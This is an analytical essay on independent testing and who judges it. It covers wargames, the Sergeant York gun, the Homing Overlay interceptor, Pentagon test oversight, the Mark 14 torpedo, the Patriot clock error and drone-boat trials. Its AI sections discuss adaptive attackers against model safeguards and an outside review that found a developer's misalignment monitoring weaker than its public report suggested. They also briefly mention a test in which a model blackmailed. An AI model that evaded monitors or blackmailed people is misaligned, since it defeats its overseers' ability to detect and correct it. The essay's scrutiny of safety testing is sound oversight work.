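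The organisers could have avoided much of the conflict. Congress required both live forces and simulation, but the command could have let Red and Blue fight to a finish on computers, recorded the result, and then run the live landings as a separate drill. Kernan told reporters that he would prefer to test many concepts in simulation, where experimenters can stop, reset and try again without wasting troops' time.

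Staffing is easier to fix than aircraft schedules. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes a recent game at the Naval War College in which more than 700 people played for nine days, 20 hours a day, with simulation central to adjudication. It was held indoors in Newport, so the comparison is only partial, but it shows that a game need not be limited to 12 hours a day.

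### What was lost and what remained useful

The command's findings included some failures that the controllers had removed from play. Late in the exercise, Blue bombed a chemical weapons site. Van Riper reports that the controllers ruled the strike completely effective, with no casualties. In September, Kernan and Cash described what seems to be the same strike as a mistake that would have spread the chemicals and killed civilians, and Cash blamed the net assessment for not including a warning. Similarly, the command refloated the fleet but still learned that its staff had missed the attack.

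Scripting does more harm when it prevents a failure from happening. Nobody can report how Blue's transports would have done against hidden air defences, or how Blue's commander would have responded to a chemical attack, because neither event took place. From 29 July, Blue no longer faced an enemy who could win, so its later victories are very weak evidence that the concept works. Van Riper adds that Blue took 23 days to bring in its forces and start its offensive, and that Red still held the southern mainland at the end, so he thought the campaign was neither rapid nor decisive.

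The official conclusions were mixed. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, report that the command's deputy commander declared the concepts "validated", which led Van Riper to go public. But Kernan said in September that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations and the net assessment needed more work. Myers also concedes that American forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale desired. Anderson and Dilegge, who both belonged to a Pentagon red team that supported the exercise, say that the people who had developed the concepts also oversaw Blue, Red and the controllers, and that the command ignored warning signs from a rehearsal against a free-thinking Red. Outsiders also reviewed the exercise for the Defense Science Board's *Report of the DSB Board Task Force on Joint Experimentation*.

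The training was much more valuable. A replacement headquarters staff from Fort Hood, Texas, learned to use the new tools with less than two weeks' notice and, by Kernan's account, did in days what had previously taken weeks or months. Blue's commander directed the final planning for the landings from a transport aircraft, linked to more than 400 planners and commanders by a system that cost about $500,000. He was out of contact for about 15 minutes while he moved from the aircraft to a ship. Army and Marine staffs also tried out a link between their command systems, which couldn't exchange data without it.

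None of this depended much on whether Red was free to win, since the messages sent during the simulated war were real. Van Riper accepts that the event may have helped develop procedures and techniques, but says it should be presented only as a training exercise. The link to the aircraft is still not evidence that the system would work against an enemy trying to jam it.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

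An AI developer who tests a model's safeguards against a fixed list of attacks is using a scripted opponent, because the model's responses don't affect which attack comes next. An adaptive attacker looks at each response, keeps the parts of the attack that seemed to help, and changes the rest.

Suppose that an assistant blocks all 300 attacks on its developer's list. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks drawn from the same source would succeed. A determined attacker doesn't have to draw from that source. If f(a) is the chance that attack a gets past the safeguards, the two kinds of test measure different things:

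fixed list: the average of f(a) over the attacks on the list

adaptive attacker: the highest f(a) that the attacker can find

If the attacker could also find every attack on the list, the highest value can't be lower than the average. So, apart from chance and grading errors, a fixed list can overstate the system's robustness against such an attacker but can't understate it. The overstatement tends to grow as the developer fixes the failures the list reveals, because f(a) falls for the listed attacks and may not fall for others.

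Repeated attempts widen it further, since even a small chance of success adds up, and someone who learns from the failures should do better still.

Fixed lists are still useful because they take few resources to run and let a developer compare two versions of a model fairly on the same attacks. An adaptive test isn't always harder, since an attacker with little skill or time may find fewer failures than a good list does. A clean result then shows only that this attacker found nothing under these rules. The developer should publish the rules with the result, including any time limit and any kinds of attack the testers excluded because they thought a real attacker wouldn't try them.

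## Does it matter who pays for the test and who judges it?

Even when a developer publishes the rules of its tests, it has chosen those rules itself, and it has usually picked the attackers and judged the results too. Downes-Martin's sponsors had similar control over the wargames they paid for. The obvious remedy is to have someone with no stake in the result make those choices and judge the outcome. The US government has tried this with weapons for more than 40 years. Its experience suggests that who pays matters less than who sets the conditions, who sees the raw data, and who is free to publish.

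### The Sergeant York gun

In the early 1980s Ford Aerospace was building the US Army an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, to protect tanks from planes and helicopters. Its radar looked for targets and its computer sorted them by type, which automated part of a gunner's work.

According to Defense Media Network, Congressman Denny Smith accused the Army of faking some test results. His examples included tests in which the target drones carried radar reflectors, which send back more of the radar's energy and make a small object look large. Testers can legitimately use reflectors to make up for a drone usually being smaller than the aircraft it stands in for. It becomes cheating when the drone ends up easier to see than the real aircraft. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need to compare the drone's radar return with that of a real Soviet helicopter.

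In 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered $54 million of further tests under battlefield conditions. Congress let the programme continue but wouldn't release the money unless he certified that the gun met its contract's specifications. A new Pentagon testing office monitored the trials, and Time quoted its director, Jack Krings, as calling the gun "not operationally effective" at protecting friendly forces. The office also found the gun unreliable. Defense Media Network reports that in one test the gun was supposed to shoot down a fast drone but locked on to the fan of a nearby latrine, which the computer had apparently classified as a slow-moving target.

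Weinberger cancelled the gun in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 of the 614 it planned to buy. He said it offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). By then the government had spent $1.8 billion, as the Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser* noted.

The test conditions changed along with the judges, so this case isn't clear evidence for independent judging. Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that in the final test, pilots playing the Russians could hover up to six kilometres from their targets, where they "quite predictably" demolished the forces the gun was protecting. The Army had argued that Soviet pilots couldn't hit anything from that distance in a real battle, especially among the hills and low cloud of Europe. Pentagon officials overruled it, and Weinberger later cited the gun's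 failure against distant helicopters as a major reason for the cancellation.

The Army had a stake in a shorter distance, but it may still have been right about Soviet pilots. If most attacks would have come from three kilometres, the test exaggerated how often the gun would fail. Someone had to choose the distance, and even a neutral judge could have chosen badly. The gun's poor reliability and the latrine fan incident are better evidence against it, since neither depended on how far away the helicopters hovered.

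The tests also left a record that other people could use. Babbitt, Muckler and Seven (1989) went back to the 1985 data to study how well the gun suited the soldiers who operated it.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

While the Sergeant York was failing, the Army was also trying to destroy a missile in flight by flying an interceptor into it. In this programme, the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army launched targets from California and interceptors from an island in the Pacific. The first three attempts missed, but the fourth hit its target in June 1984, which helped make President Reagan's much larger missile-defence plans look feasible.

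Nine years later a newspaper investigation alleged that the hit was a fraud. Scientists from the project said the organisers had rigged the fourth test to keep Congress paying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*. Congress asked its own auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to investigate.

The GAO audit *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that there had been a plan to deceive the Soviet Union. If the interceptor passed close to the target, the Army would make the near miss look like a hit. The plan was in place for the first two tests but didn't affect their results, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third. Some of the equipment stayed on the target but didn't interfere.

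GAO found that the hit in the fourth test was real. The interceptor's infrared sensor guided it to the target, which carried no homing beacon, and the collision destroyed the target without help from an explosive charge. But the organisers had made the target more visible in infrared. GAO thought this was reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would perform. The department hadn't told Congress about the deception plan or the more visible target, but GAO concluded that the department hadn't misrepresented the interceptor's performance.

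That conclusion is generous. The hit showed that an interceptor could steer into an object it could detect, which was a real achievement. It didn't show that the interceptor could detect an ordinary enemy warhead, but a member of Congress who didn't know about the enhancement would easily have assumed it did.

Outside auditors at GAO cleared the Army of the worst charge, which its own denials could not have done, and established what it had left out. But they came ten years late and had to rely on the programme's records. They could not have settled much if the Army had destroyed those records or never kept them.

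### Tesla's self-driving video

Tesla needed no government approval for the film it released in October 2016. The film showed a Model X driving through California streets and then parking itself. An opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the filming under oath in 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. The car used technology that customers didn't have and followed a predetermined route, which the team had mapped in three dimensions, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took over during practice runs, and a test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to show that it could park by itself. Elluswamy said the aim was "to portray what was possible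 to build into the system".

The film is defensible as a statement about what engineers might one day build, but it is flawed as evidence about the car because the company chose which run to show. A car that completes a route without help on only one attempt in ten has an 88 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts, and viewers could not tell the film of that run from one of a car that never fails.

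Tesla could have fixed this without an outside expert by adding a second caption that gave the number of attempts, the number of times a driver took over and the use of a special map. A sponsor that wants to impress customers has little reason to add such a caption, and nobody had the power to make Tesla do it.

### The office that reports to Congress

Congress had already created such a power for weapons. In 1983, after soldiers' rifles jammed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York did badly in early tests, the Senate voted 91 to 5 to set up an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

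*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a watchdog group that campaigns for the Pentagon's testing office, explains the office's powers. The law puts the most expensive weapons programmes under its oversight, and its director can add others. The office must approve the test plan for each programme in advance. Service personnel then run the operational tests, and the law bars the manufacturer from taking part. The office sends its own assessment to the defense secretary and to Congress. The Pentagon may not decide to build more than a small first batch, often 10 per cent of the total, until Congress has that assessment.

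The office can delay a weapon and embarrass its backers, but it cannot veto one. The secretary can still go ahead after a bad verdict, as happened with the F-35 fighter.

In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see whether the people inside would survive. An Air Force colonel, James Burton, had spent years trying to persuade the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at its Bradley troop carrier with the normal fuel and ammunition on board. Fuel and ammunition can burn and explode, so a test without them would have been much easier to pass.

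The office does report poor results. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged 4 of 11 systems operationally effective and 3 of 13 suitable for use by troops. Over the previous nine years, the share judged effective was 53 per cent. If that rate still held, chance alone would produce four or fewer out of 11 about one time in five, so the drop to 36 per cent doesn't show that weapons are getting worse.

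It also judges the tests themselves. Of the 26 it assessed that year, it found 16 adequate, 6 partly adequate and 4 inadequate. The shortcomings included simulations that nobody had properly checked, too little data, and equipment that differed from what troops would receive. Judging the tests may be an outside judge's most useful contribution, because a manufacturer is unlikely to announce that its own successful test was inadequate.

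The office's independence has limits, because the people who carry out the tests belong to the armed services. In *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, published by Responsible Statecraft, Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that these testers "ultimately answer to the service", whose leaders often want the weapon fielded quickly. In a review of tests that involve several services, GAO (1984) warned that dependence on the weapons developer and the services for expertise, planning and money might threaten the validity of the results.

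### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within seven days, and promised savings of more than $300 million a year.

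News reports and politicians have put the cut at anything from a half to three-quarters, mainly because they count different people. They also disagree about how many weapons programmes the office stopped watching:

| What the figure counts | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised civilian posts, filled or vacant | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 by January 2026 |
| Civilian and military staff together | 94 | 45, the limit in the memo |
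| All programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes on the list for operational testing | 251 | 152 |

The figure of 94 staff, 82 civilian and 12 military, comes from a defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A reduction from 94 to the memo's 45 is a cut of about half. The auditors counted only civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. That is a fall of 76 per cent, slightly more than the 74 per cent in the letter from Senator Warren's office.

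The 45 posts of January 2026 are all civilian, and match the memo's total only by coincidence. They come from a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The table's entries for May 2025 add up to only 89, perhaps because it has no rows for directorates that the office later closed. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 of the 126 posts were filled, which doesn't match the official's count of 82 civilians either. By the auditors' figures, the office now has a little over a third of its former civilian posts.

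Hegseth has a serious argument for speed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a speech that November (Military Times, 2026). A soldier who waits three extra years for a well-tested weapon must keep fighting with the old one, and a new weapon with known faults may be better than the old one. Former officials were divided about the cuts. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), some said the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, others granted that weapons might arrive sooner but worried about losing an independent check.

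The argument works only if the office was causing much of the delay. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments found it didn't cause undue delay or expense. If those assessments are right, the Pentagon lost a good deal of information and gained very little speed.

GAO looked at the results in June 2026. The remaining staff told the auditors they had more programmes to watch, some in fields they didn't know, including electronic warfare. When the contractor that manages the office's test data had to stop work, they lost access to the data for about two months. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

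The office has the weakest coverage of programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a Pentagon fast track that lets them skip many of the usual steps. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. The cuts are partly responsible, but fast-track programmes also fall outside the office's formal mandate, and Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. The staff feared that the services might choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

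Some programmes left the oversight list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, not for lack of staff. The removal of the Army's new rifle, the XM7, is harder to explain. POGO points out that the office stopped overseeing the rifle's operational testing in 2025, although it had recently reported that the rifle and its sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

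Military Times notes that GAO found a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops unnoticed. That is only slightly reassuring, because nobody would have recorded such a fault, and a year is a short time for soldiers to discover it through use.

The office presents the changes as an improvement. In its annual report, it says it has kept its objectivity and proposes to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational testing, using data from all three and from early service. There is a good case for this because faults are much cheaper to fix before production begins. But if the contractor's tests count towards the final verdict, that verdict will again rest partly on conditions the contractor chose.

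### Reports behind a login

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Readers now need a Pentagon access card to see the reports. According to Responsible Statecraft, the department said that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

The worry has some basis, since the reports describe what is wrong with American weapons and software can now read all of them in minutes. But removing the reports did little to address it. POGO found on 17 August that anyone with the direct web address could still open many of the files, and it published its own archive. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the reports would surely have saved them years ago.

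The removal may also be illegal. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version with no restrictions on distribution, and POGO cites another statute that requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation by 26 August.

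Congress can still obtain the reports, so the office can still do part of its job, but journalists, voters and soldiers' families have lost the easiest way to check whether Congress acted on them. When an independent judge reports only in private, a customer can much more easily ignore the findings, though one who wants the truth can still use them.

### Who marks an AI developer's tests

AI developers commission most of their own safety tests, decide what counts as a pass, and mostly control what outsiders see. No public body has the power over them that the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has over weapons programs, which is to approve a test plan in advance and then delay large-scale production until it has reported the results.

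The most informative recent example is a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of a risk report by Anthropic. In a risk report, a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models pursuing aims their makers didn't intend, was low. METR published its review on 20 October.

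METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The distinction matters for the next model because good safeguards might still work on a more capable successor, but limited ability would no longer keep the risk low. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk.

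METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful, independent reader of the public report would therefore have been too reassured. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help somebody evade it. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting a critic see the examples and report what it concluded from them.

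The review is itself limited because METR was judging a case that Anthropic had built, largely from evidence Anthropic had chosen to collect. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal documents. That gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them, much as an auditor has with clients who pay its fees, though it doesn't seem to have held back in this review.

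An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require this. California already makes these developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but a framework is the company's own account of what it intends to do.

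Much will depend on how auditors are chosen and paid. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In a randomised experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

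Who pays can matter a great deal, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payments rather than the repeat measurements. AI is also harder to audit than a chimney. An engineer can measure smoke again the next day and compare the result with a legal limit, but no comparable limit exists for a model's tendency to deceive. If auditors in Illinois check only that a company followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily.

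### Do laboratories gain from looking dangerous?

Some critics think AI companies want their systems to fail these tests, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Frightening results attract investors and headlines, and may lead governments to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, said in 2023 that some big companies were stoking fears of extinction to get rules that would hold back open-source competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to capture its regulators.

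The critics can point to some precedents. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared misuse, and the decision brought enormous publicity. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Arms makers and armies are also tempted to exaggerate what their products can do. The plan to fake hits in the Homing Overlay tests was an attempt to make an American weapon look more formidable than it was.

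But that case also shows why a motive to deceive isn't enough to discredit a result. The Army did plan to deceive people, but the hit in the fourth test was genuine. GAO settled the matter by examining how the target was destroyed. A sceptic of an alarming AI result should likewise read the transcripts, ask how many scenarios the experimenters tried and discarded, and run the test again. Anthropic made this easier in the blackmail case by releasing its code. Outsiders can also check many claims about a model's abilities once the model is on sale, so a company that exaggerated would risk its customers noticing.

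Some of the companies' behaviour also fits the charge poorly. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is only weak evidence of this, since a company can advertise its caution by shelving a model, and a successor came out within weeks. The METR review is stronger evidence. When Anthropic had to state formally how dangerous its models were, it said the risk was low, and METR, the outside reviewer, found the evidence too thin.

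A company probably has both incentives, because it gains if people believe that its technology is powerful enough to be dangerous and that it has the danger under control. There is reason to be wary of exaggerated ability in a product launch or a plea for regulation, and of exaggerated safety in a document that justifies a release.

People can also lean towards alarm without any financial motive. In their criticism of research on AI scheming, Summerfield and colleagues suggest that many of the researchers belong to a close community that already expects dangerous AI and may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. An outside evaluator can share that outlook. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and people who spend their careers looking for dangerous behaviour are unlikely to be indifferent about finding it. Paying such an evaluator from a neutral fund would not change that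 outlook. Letting somebody who doubts the whole threat read the same transcripts would help more.

### What an outside judge can't fix

If an AI agent completes a thousand test runs without failing, its true failure rate could still plausibly be 0.3 per cent, whoever paid for the tests. Independent testers are also bound by the physical limits of the test. DOT&E reports that some ranges are too small for modern weapons, that safety rules prevent realistic attacks, and that its testers are not allowed to try to hack some networks. Its staff can object to these limits in a report, but they still have to judge the weapon on the tests that were run.

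Outsiders usually know the system less well than its makers do. A developer's engineers may have spent months learning how to get the best out of a model. An evaluator who gets two weeks and a restricted version may fail to make the same model do anything dangerous and honestly report that it seems harmless, which would make the independent result the less accurate one. Excluding the maker, as American law does for operational tests of weapons, protects the testers' judgment from pressure but also loses the advice of the people most likely to know how the weapon will fail. The testers can recover some of that knowledge by getting the maker's failure records before they start.

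The Illinois audits also have a timing problem. A rifle stays much the same for decades after its operational test, but AI companies now release several models a year. By the time a yearly auditor arrives, customers will have been using some of those models for months, and the company will have already replaced others.

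## How far did test conditions match use for autonomous weapons?

Independent testers who report every failure can still miss the important one if their trial leaves out the condition that causes it. Before the Second World War, the US Navy tested its main submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, in many trial runs and sent each torpedo to the fleet with a log of its results. According to Defense Media Network, American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 sinkings, a figure later reduced to 109 based on Japanese records. Many torpedoes missed because of poor aim, but well-aimed ones also passed under their targets, exploded early, or hit the hull without exploding.

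### The Mark 14 torpedo

After a submarine fired a Mark 14, the torpedo controlled its own depth and detonation, so nobody could correct an error in either. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, and the tests hid this error in two ways.

One difference between test and combat torpedoes was weight. Testers replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo would float and the Navy could recover it. The two heads once weighed about the same. But the Bureau of Ordnance, which developed the Navy's weapons, kept enlarging the warhead's charge, from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of a stronger explosive, and the exercise heads no longer matched its weight. The Bureau's official history, *Torpedoes*, says testers fired some full-weight dummies, but too few to reveal the problem.

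The other was harder to spot. The torpedo's depth gear worked by measuring water pressure, but water rushing past the tail lowered the pressure there, so the gear read too shallow and steered the torpedo too deep. According to a 1996 history published by the Naval Submarine League, the recorder used to check the depth sat at another point on the torpedo where the pressure was low by almost the same amount, so both instruments gave nearly the same wrong depth. The recorder read correctly in a tank of still water. The error grows with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

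According to the official history, the testers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, where the holes showed the torpedoes' actual paths, but when the holes didn't match the recorder's readings, they trusted the recorder. Destroyer History is therefore too generous to the testers when it argues that firing through nets would have exposed the fault long before the war. In 1938, destroyer crews practising off California saw many torpedoes come up with mud on their heads in 90 feet of water. The Bureau sent an officer, who gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

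In June 1942 submariners in Western Australia hung a fishing net across a bay and fired three torpedoes weighted like live ones through it. *Hit Or Miss*, in Invention & Technology, reports that two torpedoes set to run at 10 feet went through the net at 25 and 18 feet, and one set at zero went through at 11. The Bureau of Ordnance criticised the method, but it repeated the tests after Admiral King, the head of the Navy, intervened. In August it confirmed that the torpedoes ran ten feet too deep.

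Once the depth was corrected, crews began to notice faults in the exploder, a secret device meant to sense a ship's magnetism and set off the charge beneath the keel, where there is no armour. The Navy sank an old submarine with it in May 1926, then ran no more destructive tests of it before the war. The official history mentions one shot, which worked. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* says there were two, one of which failed. Even a single success would have been very weak evidence of reliability, because by the formula for a clean trial, with n = 1, it rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

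The Navy kept testing the exploder without live warheads, mostly at one magnetic latitude. At its torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, the earth's magnetic field dips about 60 degrees below the horizontal. The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the field. A ship changes that part most sharply, and closest to its keel, in places where the earth's field is nearly vertical. Near the magnetic equator the field is nearly horizontal, so an exploder that worked off New England might go off too early in the Pacific, or not at all. Submariners thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put it at no more than 2 per cent. In mid-1943 Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had the magnetic feature switched off.

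That left the part of the exploder that worked on impact. The same mechanism had performed well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at the Mark 14's 46 knots, the forces in a head-on hit were nearly twice as great, enough to bend the firing pin's guides. Glancing hits were gentler, so torpedoes that hit head-on were more likely to be duds. In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a huge Japanese tanker. Its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced explosions. Submariners at Pearl Harbor then fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates until they found the cause. The remedy was a lighter firing pin and a stronger spring.

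Each fault had hidden the next. Suppose that 70 out of 100 well-aimed torpedoes pass under the target and that half of all impacts produce duds. Crews see 70 deep runners and 15 duds, and naturally blame the depth. Once the Navy corrects the depth, crews see 50 duds in the next 100 well-aimed shots. Testers who stop at the first fault they find can easily miss the others.

Live testing would have cost far less than the torpedoes fired in the war. At about $10,000 per torpedo, a hundred shots would have cost $1 million plus some old ships to sink, while submarines fired about $14 million worth of torpedoes in 1942 alone. The usual excuse for the thin testing is still money, because the whole Navy had less than $350 million a year on average from 1923 to 1934. Secrecy did as much harm. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target so that neither would be damaged, which was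 the path the magnetic exploder was meant for. But the Bureau hid the device from the fleet until 1941, so it lost years of nearly free tests.

*A New Perspective* calls the first two years of the war "the real experimental test period", but even that period produced poor evidence. A mid-1943 report from the submarine command listed only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots, which understandably reassured the Bureau. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* adds that some captains switched off the magnetic feature against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Learning failure rates from use requires crews who can report faults without getting into trouble.

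Admiral Blandy, who took over the Bureau in 1941, eventually ordered it to test every torpedo device before adopting it, in "conditions simulating as nearly as possible those which will be encountered in battle". This rule works well if the testers know what the battle will be like.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The US Army designed the Patriot air defence system for a war in Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. The Army expected batteries to move often to avoid being found, and to run for only a few hours in each place. In the Gulf War of 1991, batteries sat in fixed positions in Saudi Arabia and Israel to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about 3,750 miles an hour. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 Americans. The battery protecting the air base there had been running for more than 100 hours and did not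 fire at the missile.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces it to the system's clock. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends (0.000110011001100…), just as a third never ends in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. If one bit holds the sign, 23 are left for the fraction:

stored value = 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.099999905

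error per tick = 0.1 − stored value ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so the clock was off by 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds, which agrees with GAO's figure.

A third of a second matters because of how the radar tracked a missile. After the first detection, the computer predicted where the missile would be next, and the radar then processed only a small window around that point, called the range gate. The window shifted by the clock error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second:

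| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target fell outside the window and the system lost it. The flaw was harmless under the conditions the designers had in mind. After four hours of running, against an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour (about 670 metres a second), the window would have shifted by only 9 metres. At Dhahran the system had run 25 times as long and the target was about three times as fast, so the shift was about 75 times as large. A tester who varied only the running time or only the speed would have seen a much smaller effect.

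The Army learned of the problem from field use, two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February they reported to the Army's project office that the window had moved by 20 per cent after eight hours. American commanders also had recorders but left them off because they feared the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have corrected the shift by resetting the clock.

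The project office wrote a correction within five days. But its officials thought the Israeli crews were unusual in running the system for eight hours, and nobody calculated the error for longer runs. The error grew in proportion to running time, so a 20 per cent shift at eight hours meant a 50 per cent shift at 20 hours, when the system could no longer track a Scud. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

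The Army could have staged this failure without firing a missile, by leaving one battery's computer on for four days and then feeding it a simulated Scud. GAO's investigators later intercepted simulated Scuds at the Army's software laboratory in Alabama. The original designers can hardly be blamed for leaving out such a trial, because nobody then planned to use the Patriot this way. But by the autumn of 1990 the Army had put batteries in fixed positions and was changing their software to deal with Scuds, and it still didn't run an endurance test until after the attack.

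### The drone-boat trials of 2025

The Patriot's clock would have drifted even with nothing else around it. In the US Navy's 2025 drone-boat trials off California, however, much of the trouble came from how machines and software made by different companies worked together.

In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and went idle, which made them a hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, and personnel were towing them in until nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen. In the Navy's follow-up report, which The Wall Street Journal saw, sailors complained that company representatives had misguided the military. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Journal's account. The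 Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

On 23 June, support vessels were towing drone boats out for another test when one drone boat suddenly accelerated, capsized its support boat and threw the captain into the water. The captain was unhurt, and the Navy ended the test early. The drone boats were GARCs, small fast craft built by BlackSea Technologies, and the rival companies Anduril and L3Harris had each written software to run them. The Pentagon had less than two months left to deliver the thousands of drones it had promised. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which says that the crews had put the engines in neutral and turned the autonomy off before the accident. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), somebody had sent "an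 inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

In July, at an event meant to showcase the Pentagon's best boats, a drone boat made by Saronic stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix its software, a GARC came in fast from starboard, rode up over the stationary boat's foredeck, crashed back into the water and apparently kept going. We don't know whether the GARC's software failed to detect the other boat or a person was steering, since a GARC can run either way. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) reports that a source told Reuters both this accident and the one in June came from human error and software failure, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

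Three months earlier, the Navy office buying the boats had praised a demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels as "a major step forward". That may have been fair, because a program can run one kind of boat well and still fail when another company's boat breaks down in front of it. Four types of boat and three autonomy programs make 12 combinations. Any two of those can meet in 78 ways, counting meetings between two of the same kind, and a maker testing its own boat with its own software covers one of them.

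These trials did find faults before a war, as their supporters would want, but the Navy was already buying the boats in bulk. BlackSea was producing dozens of GARCs a month and had delivered more than 100 by August 2025. The Navy can correct software on boats it already owns, but the correction has to reach them in time, and at Dhahran a software correction arrived too late.

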